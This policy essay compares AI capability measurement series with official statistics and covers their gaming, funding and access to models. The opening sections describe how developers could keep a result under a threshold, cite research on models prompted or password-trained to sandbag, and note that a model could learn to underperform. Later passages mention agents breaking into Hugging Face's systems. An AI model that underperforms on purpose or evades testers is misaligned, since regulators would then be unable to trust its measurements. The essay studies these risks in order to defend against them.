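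A company can plan a training run to end just under a compute threshold, much as it can keep its headcount under one. A time horizon is harder to target, because a company can't plan for 7.9 hours when the interval runs from 5 to 66. But it can exploit the noise if it chooses which test counts. If it had Opus 4.6 tested on five independent sets of tasks, each as noisy as METR's, the lowest result would typically be about 7.5 hours, and reporting only that result would put the model below an 8-hour threshold.

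A developer can lower its result without falsifying anything by testing with a low token limit, a plain scaffold or an early version of the model. Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars. Its software detected the official emissions test and turned the exhaust controls fully on only then, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Language models can also be made to underperform on selected tests. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless questions. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. A company subject to a legal trigger would have a reason to deliberately make its model underperform, and a model might learn to do so without instruction if its developers kept selecting versions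 that scored below the threshold.

France has since softened its rule. Under a 2019 law, many of the duties begin only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. Firms that pass the threshold briefly now avoid those duties, but a five-year delay would defeat the purpose of an AI trigger. Graded duties are a better remedy for AI, because a company gains little by staying just below a threshold that requires only a notification.

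The regulator should also have an outside tester, rather than the company, choose the tasks, the scaffold and the model version. All results would count, and a company that wanted to rebut a presumption could add new evidence but not withdraw old results. To detect hidden abilities, testers need permission to retrain a copy of the model on similar tasks, which often brings back a suppressed skill. Some months after release, they should also run unannounced tests on the version that customers use.

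Economists could detect French firms bunching just below a regulatory threshold because they had records of nearly every firm. A regulator with a few dozen frontier models will never have enough of them to detect a gap above its threshold. It has to look for avoidance in companies' training plans, discarded test runs, and the messages of the people who decided when to stop. This requires a legal right to see those records and protection for employees who report what they know.

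## How statistics offices protect a long-running series

When a number triggers a duty or a payment, the people affected have a reason to influence how it is calculated. Statistics offices have dealt with this for decades, because pensions, bonds and elections depend on their figures. They protect their series mainly through rules about who chooses the methods and how results are published.

### What makes a statistic official

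A statistic is official if a designated public body produces it under rules such as the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), whether or not the figure is accurate. The UN's Statistical Commission first adopted these ten principles in 1994. Under them, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, publish their sources and methods, keep data about individual people and companies confidential, and use those data only for statistics. Agencies may also comment when someone misuses their figures.

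The European Union has had its own statistics code since 2005. Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), a notice for the code's anniversary, still refers readers to the 2017 edition. That edition requires a country's law to state the grounds for removing the head of its statistics office, and it rules out any grounds that compromise professional independence.

Britain also has an outside regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). *OSR launches a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics* describes it as independent of ministers and separate from the offices that produce the figures. OSR assesses statistics against the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) and accredits those that comply. If it later withdraws accreditation, the producer can keep publishing the statistics but must tell readers that they are no longer accredited.

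### Dates, access and revisions

The American rules go back to a dispute in 1971, when the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it presented unemployment figures, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*. The White House's budget office responded with a directive on releasing economic indicators. Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* counts 36 series that it now covers. The main rules in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) and in the British code each prevent a particular failure:

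| Rule | How it works | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed in advance | US agencies announce next year's dates by the end of December. UK producers keep a 12-month calendar and usually publish at 9.30am. | A minister holds back bad news until after an election. |
| Equal access | US agencies may show the press a figure under embargo at most 30 minutes early. | Insiders trade on the number. |
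| Facts apart from politics | US officials have to wait before commenting. UK releases contain no ministerial statements. | Readers get the government's interpretation before the figure. |
| Notice of new methods | US agencies announce a change to a monthly series at least three reports ahead. UK producers also recalculate past values where they can. | Users mistake a new method for a new trend. |
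| Orderly revisions | Agencies label preliminary figures, make routine revisions on schedule and explain all others. | A producer quietly changes an embarrassing number. |
| Consultation | UK producers ask users before they start, stop or change a series. | A change breaks something the producer didn't know about. |
| Regular review | US agencies evaluate each series every three years, including the size and direction of its revisions. | A bias persists because nobody looks for it. |

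These rules have exceptions, which can lead to leaks. The American directive lets the president see the figures as soon as they are ready. On 1 June 2018, more than an hour before the monthly jobs report, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. Traders took this as a sign of good news, and bond yields and the dollar rose at once. The 1985 directive also made other officials wait an hour after a release before commenting. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) revised that interval.

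The rules treat planned changes differently from mistakes, a distinction that would have helped METR's readers in early 2026. Under the American directive, METR would have announced its new task suite months before using it. It would have published the March correction to its curve fitting, with an explanation, as soon as the correction was ready, because an agency shouldn't leave a known error in place to keep to its release schedule.

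### A flaw that investors had paid for

Britain still uses the Retail Prices Index (RPI), an old measure of inflation, to set rail fares, the interest on student loans and the payments on some government bonds. For many items in the RPI, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) combines individual price changes using the Carli formula, which takes their arithmetic mean. Its newer indices use the Jevons formula, which takes the geometric mean.

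The Office for National Statistics (2018) shows the difference with two products. One goes from £10 to £12.50 and back to £10, and the other from £20 to £10 and back to £20. The Carli index for the two steps together is

$$\frac{1.25 + 0.5}{2} \times \frac{0.8 + 2}{2} = 0.875 \times 1.4 \approx 1.23,$$

so it shows prices 23% higher although nothing has become more expensive. The Jevons index returns to exactly 1.

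In 2010 the ONS began collecting more clothing prices, which fluctuate a lot, and this nearly doubled the gap between the two formulas' results. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *RPI and CPI a tale of two formulae* (2017), the same data showed that clothing prices rose 15% between January 2010 and summer 2016 using the Jevons formula, and 80% using Carli.

In 2012 the ONS consulted users on a correction to the Retail Prices Index (RPI). It concluded that keeping the series as it was had "significant value to users", because people had bought bonds and signed contracts based on it. The RPI lost its accreditation in 2013, but the ONS kept publishing it. An independent review in 2015 recommended keeping it only as a legacy measure, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *The Retail Prices Index (RPI)*.

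A House of Lords committee found this indefensible and accused the Authority of refusing to correct an error it openly admitted, according to the UK Parliament's *Fix RPI or risk breaching statutory duty*. The committee estimated that the clothing change added 0.3 percentage points to annual RPI inflation, according to Wired-Gov's *Retail Price Index must be fixed, says Lords Committee* (2019). Over 20 years that adds about 6% to anything that rises with the index, which hurts commuters and students and benefits bondholders.

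The law was also an obstacle, because until the last of certain bonds matures in 2030, a change to the RPI that would materially harm their holders needs the consent of the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister. Norgrove (2019), then chair of the Statistics Authority, told the committee that the Authority had recommended bringing the methods of a better index into the RPI, and that the Chancellor would consult on doing so between 2025 and 2030. The government later chose 2030 for the change, 20 years after the clothing change.

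*Consumer Price Indices in the UK* (Courtney, 2016) disputes that the RPI is the faulty index, and argues that most of its gap with the main consumer index arises because the latter understates inflation. Norgrove also conceded that experts will probably never agree on one formula. This disagreement makes the case more instructive for AI regulators, because disputes about how to measure time horizons are no closer to being settled, and a company that gains from the old method will probably find a respectable expert to defend it.

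A law that names an AI series should state what happens when the producer changes the method. It could refer to the current version of the series and require the producer to publish a converted threshold with each revision. Companies could challenge the conversion, but they couldn't force the producer to keep using an inferior method.

### The survey people stopped answering

Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a sample of households whether anyone is working or looking for work. Nearly half of the sampled households responded in 2013, but only about 17% did in the third quarter of 2023. Interviewers had stopped visiting homes during the pandemic, and the ONS had just ended a temporary increase in the sample. In October 2023 it suspended the survey's estimates and used tax records and benefit claims to estimate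 the changes since the last figures it trusted.

The ONS resumed publishing the survey estimates in February 2024, with new weights and the label "official statistics in development". It revised the unemployment rate for autumn 2023 from 4.2% to 3.9%. For months, the Bank of England had been setting interest rates with little reliable data on how tight the labour market was.

A low response rate does harm when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. If $r$ is the response rate, the error is

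$$(1 - r) \times (\text{rate among those who answer} - \text{rate among those who don't}).$$

Suppose the unemployment rate is 4% among people who answer a survey and 5% among people who don't. The survey reports 4% whatever the response rate. That is about 0.5 percentage points too low if 48% of people answer, and about 0.8 points too low if 17% do. Statisticians correct part of this error by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, but they can only do this for characteristics they know about.

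The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) planned to replace its Labour Force Survey with an online version in March 2024, but by the end of that year it warned that the replacement might not be ready until 2027. Response rates had been falling for a decade, so the ONS had time to run both surveys side by side while the old one still worked. The producer of an AI series should likewise publish an equivalent of a response rate, the share of frontier models it measured within, say, two months of release.

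### A commissioner dismissed

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its June estimate from 147,000 to 14,000 and its combined estimate for May and June by 258,000 (Value the Markets, *Trump removes official overseeing jobs data after dismal employment report*). President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed that the numbers were "RIGGED" (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025).

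Revisions are a normal part of the process, as PolitiFact pointed out. Some employers answer late, and the BLS publishes a first estimate without them because markets and officials don't want to wait. Commissioner McEntarfer lost her job over large downward revisions. A year later, Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data. Hours before the Senate confirmed McEntarfer's successor in August 2026, the BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones she lost her job over. The agency had been under an acting head for a year, so it is hard to blame the revisions on one commissioner.

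The commissioner is the only political appointee at the BLS. Career staff compile the figures by published methods, so a new commissioner would find it difficult to change a number unnoticed. But the president was able to remove the commissioner, because the four-year term carries no protection against dismissal. The administration had also disbanded the boards that gave the BLS outside advice on its methods.

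Neglect has damaged the series more than the dismissal has. A 43-day government shutdown kept the BLS from conducting its household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the agency's history. Mutikani also reports that more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that the BLS had stopped publishing about 350 price indexes.

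Producers of AI measurements face the same danger with their first estimates. METR often publishes its reading for a new model within weeks, and later corrections have moved several readings by a third or more. If a minister has already quoted the first value, the revision will look political. The American directive has a useful test. An agency has to improve its first estimates if revisions are large compared with the usual change between periods, or if they keep going in the same direction. If the revisions are large but don't keep going in the same direction, the agency also has the option of publishing later.

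### Why reported crime goes up

Surveys and tests at least set out to measure something directly. Many official counts, including police records, depend on somebody deciding to report an event:

$$\text{count} = \text{events} \times \text{share reported} \times \text{share recorded}.$$

In April 2002 the police in England and Wales adopted a common standard under which officers record a crime when a victim reports one, unless there is credible evidence that it didn't happen. Recorded crime rose by 7% over the following year. The Home Office estimated that the standard had added about 10% to the count, so recorded crime would have fallen by about 3% under the old rules.

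The police didn't follow the standard consistently. In 2014 inspectors compared what victims had told the police with what officers had recorded, and found that 19% of reported crimes, including a third of violent ones, were missing. Police crime figures lost their accreditation that year. If a police force goes from recording 67% of reported violence to recording 90%, its figures rise by 34% even if the number of assaults stays the same. Over the next five years recorded violence more than doubled, partly because recording improved, while a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime showed no such increase.

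### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on press reports, listed 233 incidents for 2024, up from 149 in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index publicised this as a 56% increase. Wider use of AI, more attention from journalists, and editors' decisions about what to include may all have contributed to the rise.

The figure also isn't adjusted for how much AI is used. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million a year later. If AI use as a whole grew at that rate, incidents per user fell by almost half. The number of users is a poor measure of exposure when the concern is a few autonomous agents inside companies, so hours of agent activity would be better. The companies know this number, and OpenAI already publishes a version of it for its own researchers.

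Mandatory reporting will change the share of incidents that get reported, and the change will differ by jurisdiction. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", where a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If an agent broke out of a company's test environment and wiped another firm's files, the incident would probably count under the EU rules but might not under California's. New York's rules start in January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, so its early reports will contain more guesses that need correcting later.

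If a new reporting duty works, the count of incidents will jump. When companies go from disclosing one incident in five to three in five, the count triples even if the number of incidents stays the same. Officials should therefore start a new series on the date the duty begins and keep the old press-based count running beside it for comparison. They also need an equivalent of the police inspection, in which an auditor reads a random sample of a company's internal logs and checks how many of the reportable events it reported. The equivalent of the victim survey would ask businesses about AI incidents, including those they did not report. Britain's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey already does this for hacking.

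The published totals will need care as well. From 2027, California must produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of its reports. The law covers so few companies that one incident more or less may change the total noticeably, and readers won't be able to tell whether one developer had five incidents or five had one each.

### Which rules suit AI

Equal access at release matters more as AI companies move toward going public. A test result showing one company's next model far ahead of its rivals could move share prices, yet testers routinely discuss results with the developer before publication. The developer may need to check for factual errors, but the producer should keep a list of everyone who saw the result early, as UK statisticians do. The right to comment on misuse would also be easy to apply to AI measurements. METR's staff already comment in this way when they ask people not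 to read too much into a single estimate.

The publication calendar needs adapting for AI because companies choose when to release models. A producer could publish the trend on a fixed day each quarter and each model's result a fixed number of weeks after its release. This would prevent developers from having a flattering result published on launch day and an unflattering one much later.

Notice periods for AI measurements have to be shorter. If notice spans three monthly reports, it lasts about three months, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by almost 80% in that time. Four weeks' notice with both versions published side by side would protect users better than a long notice with no overlap. Consultation can't take years either, but a producer can ask users once how to handle revisions in general instead of asking before each one.

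Some of the protections depend on a large population. If one household refuses to answer the Labour Force Survey, the ONS's estimates barely change. The AI series follow only a few dozen models, and the trend depends on the ones that set records. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice that of the previous leader. Without that result, the record would not have changed, and an official might have concluded that progress had paused.

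Statistics offices can sometimes require businesses to answer their questions. Under a 1947 law, British businesses can be fined for ignoring compulsory surveys from the Office for National Statistics. No comparable law makes AI companies answer a measurement office's questions about their models. Testers can usually buy access to a released model, but they need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one or to read the company's internal records.

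Confidentiality is the hardest rule to transfer to AI measurement. Companies answer statisticians fairly honestly because the office may not pass their answers to the tax authorities. Under the UN principles, an agency that measured a model's ability to hack couldn't hand the result to a regulator for enforcement. It also couldn't hide the company's identity, since readers would recognise the top-scoring model. Governments could have a statistics office publish industry-wide trends, such as spending on AI research or hours of agent work, and a separate regulator test individual models under inspection powers. Some companies would then have to supply similar data twice, but that seems a reasonable burden in exchange for one set of figures that nobody has a legal reason to distort.

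### Proposals for a public office

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI systems and their effects, starting with small pilot projects. They argued that governments would otherwise depend on companies for information and notice dangers late. Clark also co-founded Anthropic that year, so one of the earliest proposals came partly from someone whose own company would be measured.

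In 2024, Merlin Stein and colleagues used nine other industries as a guide to who should test AI models. They recommended that public bodies run the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms run most of the others under public supervision. Officials with a duty of secrecy would then hold the most sensitive data. However, the recommendations were for audits, and auditors are not obliged to keep their tests comparable from year to year.

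The closest thing to an official capability series is a set of indicators from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that already produces many international statistics. The indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine human abilities, such as language, vision and problem solving, with five levels for each. Expert groups assign the levels, and they placed most AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3. The scale is easy to explain to a minister, but it only ranks systems. Several years may pass between levels, so the scale can't show whether progress is speeding up.

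New York's new law creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large AI developers and report every year. The office will have legal powers that METR lacks, but it will also enforce the law, so companies will have a strong reason to tell it only what the law requires. To protect the office's figures from interference by the state government, the state could give the person who signs the annual report a fixed term and announce each report's release date a year ahead.

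## Who runs the series: funding, staff and access to models

New York's office will have legal powers but no measurements when it starts. METR and Epoch AI produce the best-known series. Donors pay for most of their work, and neither has legal powers.

### Two non-profits

METR began as a project inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. In late 2025, it asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, one of which includes the time horizons. In August 2026, it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. METR listed 25 technical staff on its website in late November 2026.

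METR takes no money from AI companies. In an older post, its founder Beth Barnes explained that it accepted donations from their employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as those donations stayed below half of its funding. It now refuses any donation from frontier company employees or at their direction. But companies still give METR large amounts of free model usage. Barnes also described hiring as the main limit on METR's research, because AI companies offer such high pay.

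Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants worth $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other listed donations with stated amounts add up to $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Epoch also works for companies whose models it rates, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for the EU AI Office and the British government. It favours projects that give it full editorial control, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship. It holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and argues that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This hedge is reasonable for a research group, but awkward for one whose measurements might one day trigger legal duties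 for the same industry.

### Three public bodies

AISI, the British institute, has more money than METR or Epoch. The government started its forerunner with £100 million in 2023, and in 2025 AISI advertised a budget of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It cannot make a company hand over a model, but companies have cooperated, and AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

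The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, works the same way on a smaller budget. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. In August of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic, whose models the institute would test, had earlier called for $15 million more for NIST, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate focused on national security and American competitiveness.

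The US institute had also tried using a private company as a tester. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that developers could take jointly designed tests at Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale and hired Scale's chief executive to run Meta's AI work. A contract for outside testing therefore needs a clause that ends it if a developer buys a large stake in the tester.

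The EU AI Office is the only one of the five with legal powers over developers. It is part of the European Commission, which planned for it to have more than 140 staff, many of them lawyers and policy officials. It buys some of its technical knowledge from outside. METR has a contract to advise it on assessing loss of control, and Epoch has consulted for it on technical questions.

### What one reading costs

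Some costs recur with every model, but the cost of timing people on the tasks arises only once per suite. For METR's original suite, this took 2,529 hours, or about $126,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Spread over the 33 models in that series, that comes to about $3,800 per model.

For each new model, METR has to set up access, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before launching about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, so METR has to restart some of them. Programs and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people check them. If three people spend two weeks on all this and each costs $300,000 a year, the labour costs about $35,000.

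Model usage fees depend mostly on task length. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, a thousand runs would cost at most $12,500 with the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows per task in its cyber suite. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range used 73.1 million tokens, and a thousand runs of that length would cost about $365,000, ten times the labour cost.

The free model usage that METR gets from AI companies is worth more each time METR adds longer tasks. METR would struggle to replace it at short notice, and a company could withdraw it without breaking any promise. A public grant for model usage would remove this dependence. Epoch received one worth $600,000 from Coefficient Giving in July 2026.

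Reviewing the records of long runs may become the hardest part of running the series. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than people's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that these agents' output often missed key details or was overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

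METR lacks the capacity to measure every notable release. It gives priority to measurements that feed into assessments of autonomy risk, and it can measure a model sooner if the developer cooperates, so the gaps in its chart aren't random. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and published its time horizon on the day it came out in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out the day before but wasn't added to the chart until 11 weeks later.

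### Kinds of access

| Access | What testers get | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards | Measuring what customers can use | Refusals can hide abilities, and the company can withdraw the model |
| Early access | A nearly final model, sometimes without safeguards | A result on release day | Secrecy agreements |
| Internal models | Models that only the company uses, and facts about their use | Measuring abilities before any release | The company selects the information |
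| Employee-like access | Office space, internal systems and staff | Checking how the company reaches its own figures | Redactions and excluded subjects |
| Statutory access | Whatever the authority orders within its powers | Testing without the company's consent | Legal conditions and the authority's own skills |

Access also varies in quality within each row. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate". An evaluator with full access to a model for two days may learn less than one with ordinary access for two months.

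METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June is a good example of early access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, and the unedited reasoning, which helps reviewers see whether the model planned to cheat. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A company that can block a post can also delay an unfavorable result, so a regulator should ask which results in a series needed the developer's approval.

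METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its release. Regular assessments would also suit a measurement series, since their dates don't depend on when a company launches a product.

Testers need strict security to keep their access to models. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, but the key only gave access to public models, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

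Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

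These powers are stronger than anything METR or AISI has, but legislators wrote them for investigations. They don't clearly entitle the Commission to test every frontier model each quarter for a regular series. The Commission could argue that such testing is part of investigating systemic risk, though a company might challenge that in court. An amendment requiring developers to give a named tester routine access would remove the legal doubt.

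### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

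Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

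Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three planned tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two also run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against such ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to keep a business partner happy.

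OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR and three AI research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

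OpenAI's terms give Apollo much less access than an employee has. OpenAI decides which staff Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

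Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

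The OpenAI assessments mainly examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. None is designed to repeat a capability measurement, and Apollo's team leaves after four months. At Anthropic, METR has reviewed the company's account of automated research twice, for the February and August risk reports. This could become a half-yearly series from inside a company if METR kept its questions and baseline the same, though redactions removed much of the evidence from the latest review.

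### Series that stopped or lost trust

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested freely downloadable models on a common set of benchmarks. In June 2024 it replaced the benchmarks because they had become too easy for the models. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models, because the tests were becoming obsolete and might encourage developers to pursue the wrong goals. Those were good reasons to close a research tool, but a regulator relying on it would have needed a successor that ran alongside it for a period.

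Papers with Code disappeared more abruptly. The site collected results from research papers and charted the best score on thousands of benchmarks. Meta, which had owned it since 2019, shut it down in July 2025 and redirected visitors to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Copies of the data survive because it was published under an open licence, but the official record ends with the shutdown. Regulators who rely on a free service, even a widely used one, risk losing it when it no longer fits the owner's plans.

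Epoch presented its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in November 2024 but didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until December, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch held back a set to check whether it had. Epoch's leaders admitted that they should have insisted on being able to tell contributors earlier.

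There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But because the disclosure came late, readers had to rely on a verbal promise just when OpenAI was advertising its score. Epoch has since listed its funders and its paid work for AI companies. In 2026 that work still included an audit of FrontierMath's data and a project on open mathematical problems, both for OpenAI.

A series can also fail because the people it measures change their behaviour. In 2025 METR compared how long programmers took on tasks with and without AI. During a larger follow-up, which grew to about 40 developers, some programmers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, because they didn't want to work without it. METR now considers this method unreliable. The missing tasks probably make the measured speed-up too small, just as missing households distort the unemployment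 rate.

Withdrawing a model causes a similar loss, because the producer can't run it on a new suite. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes later tests possible, but outsiders also need the right to run the old models.

### Five ways to make a producer last

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments monitor AI themselves, and AISI has become something close to what they described. A government institute can hold secret information about weapons and hacking, and legislators can give it powers to demand access. It has to please ministers rather than donors. Britain changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and narrowed its focus in February 2025, and the American institute's change followed a few months later. Both institutes kept testing models, but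 governments can quickly change what an institute is for.

A statistics office has better protection from interference by ministers, and its staff know how to revise a series without breaking it. But it would struggle to hire people who can build scaffolds for AI agents, and its confidentiality rules suit industry-wide figures better than results for single models.

An endowed non-profit would not depend on yearly budgets. If it spent 4% of its capital a year, it would need $125 million to have an income of $5 million, and METR's $71 million would produce about $2.8 million. The larger problem is that its income would grow slowly, while the cost of timing people on ever longer tasks could grow tenfold a year. An endowment also would not give the non-profit the right to test unreleased models.

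A levy on developers' revenue could fund the series and grow with the industry. If the companies covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year. The US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and fees from the industries it regulates, including medical devices and tobacco, now cover nearly half its budget. Critics object that the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees. With only a handful of AI companies paying, each would have more influence. A law can reduce that risk by fixing the levy's formula, sending the money through the treasury and giving the payers no say in who runs the tests.

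Governments could instead pay several producers to measure the same thing in parallel. If one closed or changed its method, the others could continue, and differences between their results would expose errors that a single producer's uncertainty interval leaves out. This would cost more, and officials would have to explain why the numbers differ.

The current producers are also less independent of each other than they look. Epoch's index includes METR's horizons, and AISI uses METR's formula for its cyber horizons, so a mistake in that formula could affect the results of all three. METR runs its tests on AISI's software, and AISI donates to METR. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and Epoch. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the method behind Epoch's index, now works at METR, as does Greenblatt. A useful second producer would need its own tasks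 and human testers and a different way of calculating the result.

The most practical arrangement is probably for a government institute, funded by a levy and with a legal right of access to models, to give five-year contracts to at least two outside producers. Each contract should require the producer to deposit its tasks, code, human timings and complete run records in a public archive, under seal where necessary. If METR closed, its published code and results would survive, but nobody could test new models on its private tasks unless METR had arranged to hand them over.
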